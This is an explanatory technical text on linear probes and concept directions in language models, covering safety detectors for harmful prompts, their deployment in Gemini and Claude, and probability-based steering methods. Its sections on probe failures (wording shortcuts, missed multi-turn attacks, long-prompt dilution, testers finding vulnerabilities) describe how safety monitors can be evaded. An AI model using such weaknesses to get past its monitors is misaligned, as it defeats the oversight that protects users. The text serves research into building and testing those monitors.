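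The contrast examples matter as much as the concept examples. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues first used random photographs as the contrast for medical concepts such as "irregular vascular structures", and the classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%. But the vectors for regular and irregular structures, which should be opposites, were then often more similar to each other than to the vector for any other concept. This is probably because both had the same contrast examples, so both partly reflected the presence of any structure, regular or irregular. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret the TCAV scores from either version.

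Directions also differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two vectors at different layers can have exactly the same effect on the network only if the computation between the layers has a very special form, which is unlikely in practice. Layers can therefore give contradictory results. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for the concept "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. Layers disagreed completely for only 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in the simple pictures and 2.1% in a network trained on ordinary photographs.

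Schröder and colleagues measured how well concept directions from language models carry over to new datasets. They trained logistic regression CAVs for gender on short professional biographies, and these identified gender in other biographies from the same collection with an F1 score of 0.91. Vectors trained on different datasets scored only 0.45 on the biographies. For attributes such as gender, religion and disability in online comments, vectors scored 0.38 when trained on the same dataset and 0.23 when trained on others. The lowest score, 0.08, was on tweets labelled as African American or white English. The vectors had been trained on texts that mention race, whereas the tweets differed in dialect, so the label did not really refer to the same concept in both datasets.

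Poor separation between the two groups can be a sign of a poor contrast set. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that simple measures of separation correlated strongly with how well steering worked, even after controlling for layer and dataset. In an artificial setting where the true direction was known, better separation also went with a more accurate estimate of that direction. These findings are compatible with the results on classifier normals. Separation can help in choosing a contrast set or layer, but a formula that increases separation by cancelling noise also moves the direction further from the concept.

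## Detecting unsafe text with a concept direction

A detector only has to separate two groups of texts, so it can use a direction that describes the concept poorly. Safety researchers commonly use logistic regression probes or support vector machines.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector scores a new text with the same formula as a probe's logit and flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ:

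s = w·e + b, flag if s > τ

With the toy probe w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the activation (1, 0.5) scores 3 and the activation (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.3. A threshold of 0 flags both texts, while a threshold of 1 flags only the first. The model already computes the activation e to answer, so the detector adds only a few thousand multiplications and additions per score.

Training determines the direction, but the threshold must be chosen separately. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses the default of 0, where a logistic regression probe gives a probability of 0.5. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful requests, which should catch about 95% of similar requests.

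Harmful requests are rare, so false alarms are the main constraint. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 92% of its alarms are wrong. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it measures only how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones. A detector with a high AUC can still have a badly placed threshold, or no threshold that works well.

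### A separate direction for each domain

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, built detectors from eight small models. Four are encoders, which read a whole text at once: BERT and three models made for comparing texts. The other four generate text and have roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. The procedure for each model and domain was:

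1. Take 500 training prompts, half safe and half unsafe, and record their activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, compute the LDA direction between the two groups.
3. Project the activations of 100 other prompts onto each direction and compute the AUC. Keep the layer with the highest AUC.
4. At that layer, train a new linear probe on the 500 prompts, by logistic regression or as a support vector machine.
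5. Test the probe on all the remaining prompts. Repeat everything with four different splits of the data.

The LDA direction thus only chooses the layer, and a second direction does the detecting.

The main test was PolyGuard, a collection of more than 100,000 prompts labelled according to the safety policies of eight domains. The team also used prompts written to override a system's instructions (prompt injections) and ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 machine-written statements in which much of the hate is implicit. The table gives F1 scores for probes on two of the eight models, averaged over the two kinds of probe. The last column gives the best score among guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text.

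| Test set | BERT probe | Llama 3.2 3B probe | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Law | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Regulation (GDPR) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Regulation (EU AI Act) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Social media (three sets) | 0.72–0.75 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Prompt injection | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| ToxiGen | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

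All four generating models had F1 scores above 0.90 in finance, law and regulation, but only 0.72 to 0.75 on ToxiGen. If half of the texts in a test set are toxic, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, so the ToxiGen results are not far above that baseline. Training on 5,000 examples per class instead of 100 raised the Llama probe's F1 only from 0.74 to 0.77. This agrees with the 2022 finding that classifiers of abusive text respond weakly to implicit abuse.

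The method for choosing a layer worked: the chosen layer's AUC was always within 0.015 of the best layer's. This was sometimes easy to achieve. In BERT, the AUC for the education domain was 0.97 at every layer, so any choice would have passed. It was harder for the generating models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the AUC on ToxiGen rose from 0.55 at the start of the network to 0.83 in the middle. The validation set was also small, with only 100 examples. An AUC of 0.8 measured on 50 safe and 50 unsafe texts has a standard error of about 0.04, although comparisons between layers are more precise because every layer is tested on the same texts.

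BERT's flat results raise a more serious question about whether the probes detect anything beyond vocabulary. BERT has 12 blocks and the study reports 13 layers, so layer 0 is presumably the input to the first block, before the model has combined information from different words. A probe there already reached an AUC of 0.97 in education and 0.98 in human resources. Safe and unsafe prompts in these domains probably use such different vocabularies that a simple classifier based on word counts would separate them, but the study didn't include one for comparison.

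The comparison with guard models gives the probes an advantage. Each probe learned from 500 examples with the benchmark's own labels, while Ermellino and colleagues ran the guard models as released, with their developers' definitions of harm. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, had an F1 of 0.00 in finance and law, which suggests that its definition of harm barely overlaps with the benchmark's. The results show that a linear probe can learn to enforce a specific policy from only 500 labelled examples, but they don't show that a probe would do better than a guard model trained on the same examples.

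The team also ran a causal test on the unsafe prompts that the probe had caught. They subtracted a multiple α of the probe's direction from each activation and ran the same probe on the result. Nearly all the verdicts changed to "safe" at α below 4, while random directions changed hardly any. They conclude that the direction plays a causal role in the model's behaviour. But the language model never processed the changed activations, so the test provides no evidence about what it would have written. Subtracting the probe's direction lowers its logit by α||w||, where w is the probe's weight vector, so every verdict must change once α is large enough. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at a right angle to w and barely affects the logit.

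The title's "single direction" is therefore one direction per model, layer and domain. The team trained a separate probe for each PolyGuard domain and for each of 16 languages other than English, using 200 examples per language. The Llama 3.2 3B probes scored between 0.75 and 0.84 on these languages. The team did not test the finance probe on social media or the German probe on Thai, and such tests would be the way to look for a general safety direction.

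### New topics and new phrasings

Other researchers have run this kind of test and got much worse results. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last token's activation to separate ordinary instructions from one collection of harmful questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 99.5% on new examples from the same sources, but 42% on harmful requests from AdvBench and 29% on those from HarmBench.

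To find out what the probes had learned, the team asked GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained on AdvBench still flagged 79% of these harmless requests, but only 4% after GPT-4o rephrased them in a different style. The probe had evidently learned the typical wording of a harmful request. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a request was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so the probes were missing a distinction the models could make.

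Accuracy may overstate the failure, because each of the new test sets contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so accuracy depends entirely on where the scores fall relative to a fixed threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses the AUC instead, on 18 datasets and four models, and leaves out each dataset in turn during training. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than this stricter test, so the loss on unseen datasets is large but far from complete. Between 28 and 44% of the top sparse autoencoder features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets, and a classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. However, *When Benchmarks Lie* also found that these shortcuts do not account for the gap in AUC, as David and Fomin (2026) point out in *Prompted to Discriminate*.

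The choice of training data can reduce the dependence on wording. Tsatsos used XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests with alarming words and 200 harmful requests with the same words. For each test, Tsatsos left all requests with one kind of alarming wording out of the training data. Probes from four base models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. In this case, the activations contained information that the words alone did not provide.

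The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a set of requests written by other people, where the probes' AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier's was 0.64. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic requests, at most 3% of ordinary instructions, and 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful requests on XSTest, they caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic requests on OR-Bench. A threshold chosen on one dataset may therefore be useless on another, even if the probes' ranking of requests partly carries over.

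Schwarz examined the hardest case, in which a harmful and a harmless request concern the same topic. He collected 450 such pairs and trained difference-of-means detectors for five models on AdvBench and ordinary instructions. The detectors' AUC was at least 0.996 on new requests from broad sources, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their thresholds, the detectors still caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests in this set, but they also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B.

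The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83 to 93% of pairs, but a single threshold separates them poorly because the probe has mostly learned how dangerous the topic is. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 on one topic and 2 and 1 on another, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 2 also flags the harmless one that scored 4. Schwarz found that choosing a new threshold on matched pairs still left an average error of 23 to 33%. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models he tried, so the activations did contain it, but the original training data had not required the probe to use it.

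The detector's performance also depends on where in the text it takes the activation. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input, and used the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then deletes the instruction, so the answer the user gets doesn't change. On datasets not used to train the probe, this raised the AUC by an average of 3.8 points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model, but only 0.6 for a Qwen model whose AUC was already near the maximum. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", except at strict thresholds that allow few false alarms, where naming the real classes helped.

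Changing the model was less of a problem. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base. The difference of means between harmful and harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 across both test sets. One reason is that a probe's score depends only on movement along w, so changes perpendicular to w don't affect it. False alarms could still increase, and on the reasoning models the transferred probes flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench requests that sound harmful.

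### Long prompts and conversations

Prompts can be far longer than the short questions in these datasets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its long test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

A common linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a 40-token harmful request that scores 5 per token, and every other token scores −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would trigger an alarm 59% of the time.

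The team's results show both effects. The table compares two linear probes, the more complex probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

| Detector | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, conversations | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
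| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The two linear probes learn their direction in the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores, so you can't tell much from the direction alone about how well a detector will perform on long texts. The selected probe doesn't use a single direction. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. The team trained it only on short prompts and still got good results on long ones, whereas training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

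### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

The two can be combined in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and sends those with middling scores to the larger model. Sending on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either detector alone, and a cheaper setting still beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide, so most of these differences could be noise.

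Anthropic uses a similar design to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe that scores the exchange at every token while Claude answers. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not cause a flag. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores.

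This probe uses the activations of all layers. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, probes that used fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. This is some evidence against using a single layer, as Ermellino and colleagues do, although their models were much smaller and their texts were easier to separate. The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, which explains why combining it with them helped.

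A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a classifier with 4 billion parameters. Their complete system uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a classifier on every exchange.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At the same threshold, the probe alone would have blocked 110 times as much traffic. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic also uses a probe followed by a language-model classifier for the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5.

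The system with the probe refused 0.05% of traffic, but the paper doesn't report how many of those refusals were mistakes. An earlier two-stage system without a probe refused less, 0.036%, but cost about eight times as much to run. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to get past the new system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier one. At the earlier rate, they would be expected to find one or two in 198,000 attempts, so the evidence that the probe made the system cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it made the system harder to break.

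## Choosing steering layers and strength from classifier probabilities

A classifier that detects a concept can also be used to set the steering strength. Many steering methods add the same multiple of a vector to every activation, which is too much for some texts and too little for others. Suppose a toxicity probe has weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −8, so that ||w|| = 5 and the unit steering vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 0.84v from any activation lowers its logit by 0.84 × 5 = 4.2, however toxic the text is. The table shows the effect on three activations.

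| Activation | Probability of toxicity before | Probability after subtracting 0.84v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| (2, 1) | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| (3, 2) | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The fixed step suits the second activation, but it moves the harmless one just as far, although it needs no change, and leaves the very toxic one classified as toxic. A larger fixed step would help with the very toxic activation but push the other two further from their usual values, which can make the output less fluent. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate strength for each input in GCAV.

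### The smallest step that reaches a target

To steer away from a concept, GCAV looks for the smallest change that brings the probe's probability down to a target p₀:

minimise |ε| subject to P(e + εv) ≤ p₀

Since v = w / ||w||, adding εv changes the logit by ε||w||. The sigmoid always rises with the logit, so the probability is at most p₀ exactly when the logit is at most s₀ = logit(p₀) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)). The condition becomes

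w·e + b + ε||w|| ≤ s₀

If the logit is already at or below s₀, the answer is ε = 0. Otherwise ε has to be negative, and the value closest to zero is the one that makes the two sides equal:

ε = (s₀ − b − w·e) / ||w||

To strengthen a concept, GCAV uses the same formula when the probability is below the target, and ε is then positive.

For e = (2, 1), the logit is 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. With a target probability of 0.10, the target logit s₀ is −2.20, so ε = (−2.20 − 2) / 5 = −0.84. The new activation is (2, 1) − 0.84 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.50, 0.33), where the probe gives a probability of 0.10. For e = (1, 0.5), the probability is 0.05, which already meets the target, so the method leaves the activation unchanged. The very toxic text at (3, 2) needs ε = −2.24.

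Zhang and colleagues plotted the calculated strength against prompt toxicity and found a positive correlation. This is some evidence that the probe's logit tracks toxicity. It doesn't show that the strengths are right, because the formula makes the strength grow with the logit whatever the probe has learned.

The user still has to choose p₀. For the activation (2, 1), a target of 0.5 requires a step of −0.40, 0.10 requires −0.84, 0.01 requires −1.32 and 0.001 requires −1.78. Each further tenfold reduction in p₀ adds about the same distance, so the step grows without limit as p₀ approaches zero.

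The step needed to reach a target of 0.10 also depends on the penalty used to train the probe. If a heavier penalty halves the weights and the constant to w = (1.5, 2) and b = −4, the boundary and the direction stay the same, but the step for (2, 1) grows from −0.84 to −1.28. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR* that without any penalty, logistic regression can keep lowering its error by scaling up its weights without limit when a boundary separates the training examples perfectly. With very large weights, the probability jumps from almost 1 to almost 0 within a tiny distance of the boundary, so targets of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to almost the same activation.

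RAPTOR chooses the probe's penalty for each model, layer and concept according to accuracy on validation data, then uses GCAV's formula for the steering strength. Choosing the penalty this way also made the probe's direction more stable than using a fixed penalty. When the probe was repeatedly refitted with a fifth of the training data dropped, the median similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty.

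### Choosing layers by accuracy

If a probe can't distinguish toxic texts from others at some layer, its probability there is meaningless, and so is the steering strength calculated from it. The usual rule is to measure each probe's accuracy on new examples and skip layers where it falls below a threshold. Gao and colleagues used thresholds such as 0.8 for positive sentiment in their steering tests.

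Zhang and colleagues tested the rule by steering Llama 2 7B Chat towards positive film reviews in six groups of layers, from 0–5 and 5–10 up to 25–30. Success peaked after layer 10 and then declined, and from about layer 5 onwards it followed the probes' accuracy. The evidence is limited to six groups of layers in one model on one task, but it supports avoiding layers where the probes are inaccurate.

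The threshold can also be too strict. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) steers only at layers where its direction separates the examples with an F1 score above 0.7. On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, raising the threshold above about 0.8 made steering less effective because fewer layers qualified. The method measures F1 on the same examples used to compute the direction, which tends to inflate the score, so a threshold of 0.7 may be more lenient than it looks.

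Accuracy is least useful for choosing layers when it is high everywhere. The classifiers that separated English from French questions in Llama 3 8B Instruct were accurate at nearly every layer, so the accuracy rule would allow steering almost anywhere. But *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that the language of the input is most distinct in early layers and the language of the output in late ones. An accurate probe in an early layer may therefore detect the language of the question, which is less useful for controlling the language of the answer.

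*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) adds a second condition, selecting layers where activations separate the languages but also represent meaning in a way the languages share. This rule predicted which layers would work, avoiding a search through all of them.

Steering at several layers also complicates the calculation, because each change passes into the next block and the next probe scores an activation that earlier steering has already altered. If the change persists, the next probe's probability may already be at its target, and that layer needs no further steering. If later blocks undo the change, the method steers again. However, the probes were trained on unsteered activations, so their probabilities become less reliable as the changes accumulate.

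### Several concepts at once

Steering away from one concept can shift another. Suppose a second probe, with weights (0, 5) and constant −3, detects English and overlaps with the toxicity probe, perhaps because most of the toxic training examples were in English. At the activation (2, 1), the probability of English is 0.88. After the toxicity step to (1.50, 0.33), it falls to 0.20, and the model might switch languages.

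GCAV deals with this by solving for all the strengths together. It minimises the sum of their absolute values, subject to a target probability for every concept:

minimise Σ|εᵢ| + Σ|δⱼ|, with Pᵢ ≥ pᵢ for each concept to add and Pⱼ ≤ pⱼ for each concept to remove

Here εᵢ is the strength for adding a concept and δⱼ the strength for removing one. Every probability depends on the activation after all the shifts. Each logit is linear in the strengths, so the conditions are too, and Zhang and colleagues solve the problem with SLSQP, a standard optimisation routine.

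In the example, let the toxicity strength be δ and the English strength be ε. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the conditions for a toxicity probability of at most 0.10 and an English probability of at least 0.88 are

2 + 5δ + 4ε ≤ −2.20 and 2 + 4δ + 5ε ≥ 2

The solution is δ = −2.33 and ε = 1.87, which moves the activation to (0.60, 1.00). Both probes are now at their targets, but the toxicity strength is almost three times as large as before. In general, keeping a second concept's logit fixed multiplies the strength needed for the first by 1 / (1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. This factor is about 10 when c = 0.95. If the two vectors are identical and the targets conflict, there is no solution.

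Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with sentiment, formality and the topic of sports. They raised the strength for sports in steps while holding the other two fixed. The answers became more relevant to sports, while formality and sentiment stayed roughly stable and improved slightly. With activation addition, which adds the vectors at preset strengths, relevance to sports hardly changed while formality and sentiment varied a lot. The three concepts are not closely related, so this was a fairly easy test of whether the method can steer overlapping concepts separately.

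### LiSeCo and the shortest step in any direction

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2026), in *LiSeCo*, reach nearly the same formula from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within limits. They treat the layers of the model as successive moments in time. At each one, a controller may add any vector θ to the activation, and the aim is to keep a probe's score between a minimum and a maximum with the least total change:

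minimise Σ||θ||² subject to α_min ≤ f(e + θ) ≤ α_max at every steered layer

An exact solution would have to take into account how a change at one layer affects all the later ones. This would be slow and could not guarantee the best answer, because the layers are nonlinear. Cheng and Amo Alonso instead solve the problem separately at each layer. If the score is already within the range, θ is zero. If it is too high, then for a logistic probe

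θ = (s₀ − w·e) / ||w||² × w

where s₀ is the logit of the maximum. Their probe has no constant b. Otherwise, this is GCAV's step, since w / ||w|| is v and the remaining factor is ε. GCAV considers only movements along v, while LiSeCo allows every direction, and the proof shows that nothing shorter than GCAV's step reaches the target.

The proof applies only to the probe's score. Moving the same distance in a different direction can change the model's output more, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probes for sentiment did not give the best steering directions. However, steering along the difference of means takes a longer step to reach the same probe target. The step is 3.3 times as long if the cosine similarity between the difference of means and the probe's weights is 0.3, as was typical in the Llama model that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested.

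Michaelov and colleagues also argue for small steps when the goal is to change the language of the output. According to the semantic hub hypothesis, a sentence's activation lies closer to that of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences in the other language. They infer that the nearest point in the target language's region should preserve the meaning. This is plausible, but the nearest point across a flat boundary may not resemble any activation the model produces or correspond to a translation.

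The experiments support LiSeCo, which did at least as well as the difference of means in most of the eight models tested and needed much less tuning. The task was to steer between pairs of English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese without a prompt. A text counted as a success only if it was in the right language, was about as predictable as normal text in that language, and was closer in meaning to a correct continuation than to an incorrect one.

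### MERA and scaling by probability

Hedström and colleagues published MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention) in 2025. According to Vogels and colleagues, it uses linear probes to predict the model's errors and steers only when the predicted error passes a calibrated threshold. The steering is stronger when the predicted error is larger. "Abstention" means leaving the activation unchanged in all other cases.

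In their own tests, Vogels and colleagues ran a version that uses the difference of means instead of a probe's weights:

α = max(0, (λ − v·e) / ||v||²)

Here v keeps its original length, and λ is the calibrated threshold. If v·e is below λ, adding αv raises it to λ, so this is again the shortest step to a plane. The main change from GCAV is that calibration on labelled data sets the plane's position, instead of a probability chosen by the user.

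Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, object that MERA assumes that the texts to protect from steering resemble the texts to steer towards. If the goal is to replace toxic text with a few polite stock phrases, for example, ordinary text resembles neither group, and steering might push it towards the stock phrases. Their method, DSAS, therefore trains its probe to separate the unwanted texts from a control set of neutral ones. It takes the probe's probability h for each token and mixes the original and the steered activation:

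e′ = (1 − h)e + h·T(e)

where T is any steering method. If h is 0.05, the activation moves 5% of the way, and if h is 0.9 it moves 90% of the way. DSAS thus separates the decision about when to steer from the choice of direction, and a developer can combine an accurate probe with a difference of means. In exchange, it gives up the exact target, because nothing in the formula checks where the activation ends up. A probe that has learned nothing gives every token about the same h, which turns DSAS back into ordinary steering at a fixed strength.

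With 32 sentences in each training set, adding DSAS to contrastive activation addition reduced toxicity more than MERA did in all three models tested, under the same limits on quality loss.

### The largest step that stays in the usual range

GCAV, LiSeCo and MERA move an activation only as far as necessary, whereas Vogels and colleagues steer as far as they can while the activation still resembles those of texts with the desired behaviour. They record the activations of such texts, reduce them to their main directions of variation, and measure the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation from their average. This distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the activations naturally vary a lot. They keep the steered activation within the distance that covers 95% of the recorded texts.

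For example, in one dimension, suppose the desired texts have an average position of 5 along the steering direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The limit is then 1.96 on either side of the average, so the far edge of the range is 6.96.

- An activation at 1 moves forward by 5.96.
- An activation at 5, which is already typical of the desired texts, still moves forward by 1.96.
- An activation at 8 moves back by 1.04.

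The method differs from GCAV mainly in the second case, where GCAV would leave the activation unchanged. In more dimensions, the steering line may miss the permitted region. The method then moves the activation to the point on the line nearest to the average, which is still outside the usual range.

The team tested the method on six chat models with three open-ended writing tasks. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour. The table shows the range of the six models' average scores. The score is the share of failing answers that steering corrected, and it is negative when steering did more harm than good.

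| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.43 to 0.64 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| MERA version | −0.06 to 0.49 | 3.8 to 11.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition, strength 1 | 0.26 to 0.41 | 3.0 to 5.5 |

In-distribution steering had the highest average score in every model, and its text was only slightly less fluent than text steered at a fixed strength. But the comparison favours it, because the team tried only two fixed strengths, 1 and 1.5, and calibrated MERA's threshold on a dataset of spam messages before applying it to quite different tasks.

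The MERA results also show that a dangerous strength is hard to recognise in advance. On one of the three tasks, the smallest Gemma model produced broken, repetitive text, with a perplexity of 18.1. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to excessive strength, which averaged 0.28 on that task. But strength also averaged 0.28 on another task, where perplexity was only 3.9. Either a few steps were much larger than the average, or the strength at which the text breaks down depends on the prompt.

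### How the output changes with strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) study the output of a simplified language model in which each concept is a set of tokens and the logits are a linear function of the activation. Steering this model with a difference of means raises or lowers each token's logit at a constant rate as the strength increases.

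Suppose a vector for joy raises the logit of "joyful" by 2 and that of "happy" by 1 per unit of strength, and leaves that of "table" unchanged. Without steering, their logits are 0, 2 and 4, respectively. If these were the only tokens, their probabilities would be as follows.

| Strength | "joyful" | "happy" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
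| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, even though it is a word for the target concept, because "joyful" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak at a lower strength than related ones. The combined probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. In a useful middle range of strengths, the model therefore favours the concept but can still produce many different words. Each peak's position depends on the prompt, which is a theoretical reason to set the strength separately for each input.

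They also calculate how much steering worsens predictions of ordinary text, measured by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. In the simplified model, the increase in cross-entropy grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small, so halving a small strength cuts the increase to a quarter. The gain in the concept's probability is roughly proportional to a small strength, so halving the strength loses only about half the gain. This supports using the smallest strength that works.

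At extreme steering strengths, only the direction of the added vector matters, because transformers rescale activations before each further computation. The logits then no longer depend on the prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models, and most of the curves had the expected shapes. After strong steering towards joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". In some cases, the share of answers expressing the concept did not follow the S-shaped curve, because punctuation became the most likely token and the output broke down.

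Their theory doesn't give a formula for the best strength. They suggest finding the largest strength at which the output doesn't degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit. This requires generating and judging text, which the closed-form methods avoid.

Steering strength can also be chosen using the model's own behaviour. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions of activation space called feature basins, and chooses the strength that takes an activation to the lowest point of a basin in the steering direction. When steering between English and Chinese, this worked better than a tuned fixed strength, especially on tokens unlike those used for tuning.

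### The target probability and the text

The methods differ in what they optimise, but where they offer a guarantee, it concerns activations.

| Method | How it chooses the strength | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| GCAV (Zhang and colleagues) | Smallest step along the probe's direction that reaches a target | The probe's probability at each steered layer |
| LiSeCo (Cheng and Amo Alonso) | Smallest step in any direction that brings the score into a range | The probe's score at each steered layer |
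| RAPTOR (Gao and colleagues) | GCAV's formula with a tuned probe | The probe's probability at each steered layer |
| MERA, as Vogels and colleagues ran it | Smallest step to a calibrated threshold | The activation's position along the vector |
| DSAS (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | Another method's step, scaled by a probe's probability | Nothing exact |
| In-distribution steering (Vogels and colleagues) | Largest step within the usual range of the desired texts | Distance from those texts, if the steering line reaches the range |
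| Search based on theory (Taimeskhanov and colleagues) | Most of the concept within a limit on lost quality | Nothing for a single prompt |

Gao and colleagues set probe targets of 0.9999 or 0.0001 on four datasets, and the probability reached the target in every case. This means little, because the formula places the activation at the target by construction. The steering strength needed varied widely. For steering away from positive sentiment, the median was 3.6, but a tenth of the steps were longer than 21, and the largest step on any dataset was 249. Part of the reason may be that a probe with small weights needs a long step.

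Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target doesn't ensure good text, so they also had a language model judge continuations of neutral film prompts. The steered continuations expressed the target sentiment more strongly than those of a rival probe method, with comparable quality. But the judge removed invalid outputs before scoring, so the quality scores may leave out the broken text that overly long steps would be expected to produce.

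Cheng and Amo Alonso say their guarantee would extend to the output only if the probe correctly predicted the concept in the text at every activation the model could reach, including those that steering creates. They say this rarely holds in practice. In their tests, the probes' scores always fell within the chosen range. Lower targets for negative sentiment led to fewer negative continuations, but even the most extreme targets didn't eliminate them. Changing the target moved the output across the whole range only when switching from English to Spanish.

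Even that result depended on the type of text. On prompts similar to the probes' training data, the average probability that a continuation was in Spanish was 0.99 for Llama 3 8B and 0.91 for a small Gemma model. On proceedings of the European Parliament, it was still 0.99 for Llama but only 0.61 for Gemma, and on computer code it was 0.89 for Llama and 0.29 for Gemma. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. The probe was trained only on English and Spanish, so its training did not require it to distinguish Spanish from related languages, and an activation could meet the target while the model wrote French.

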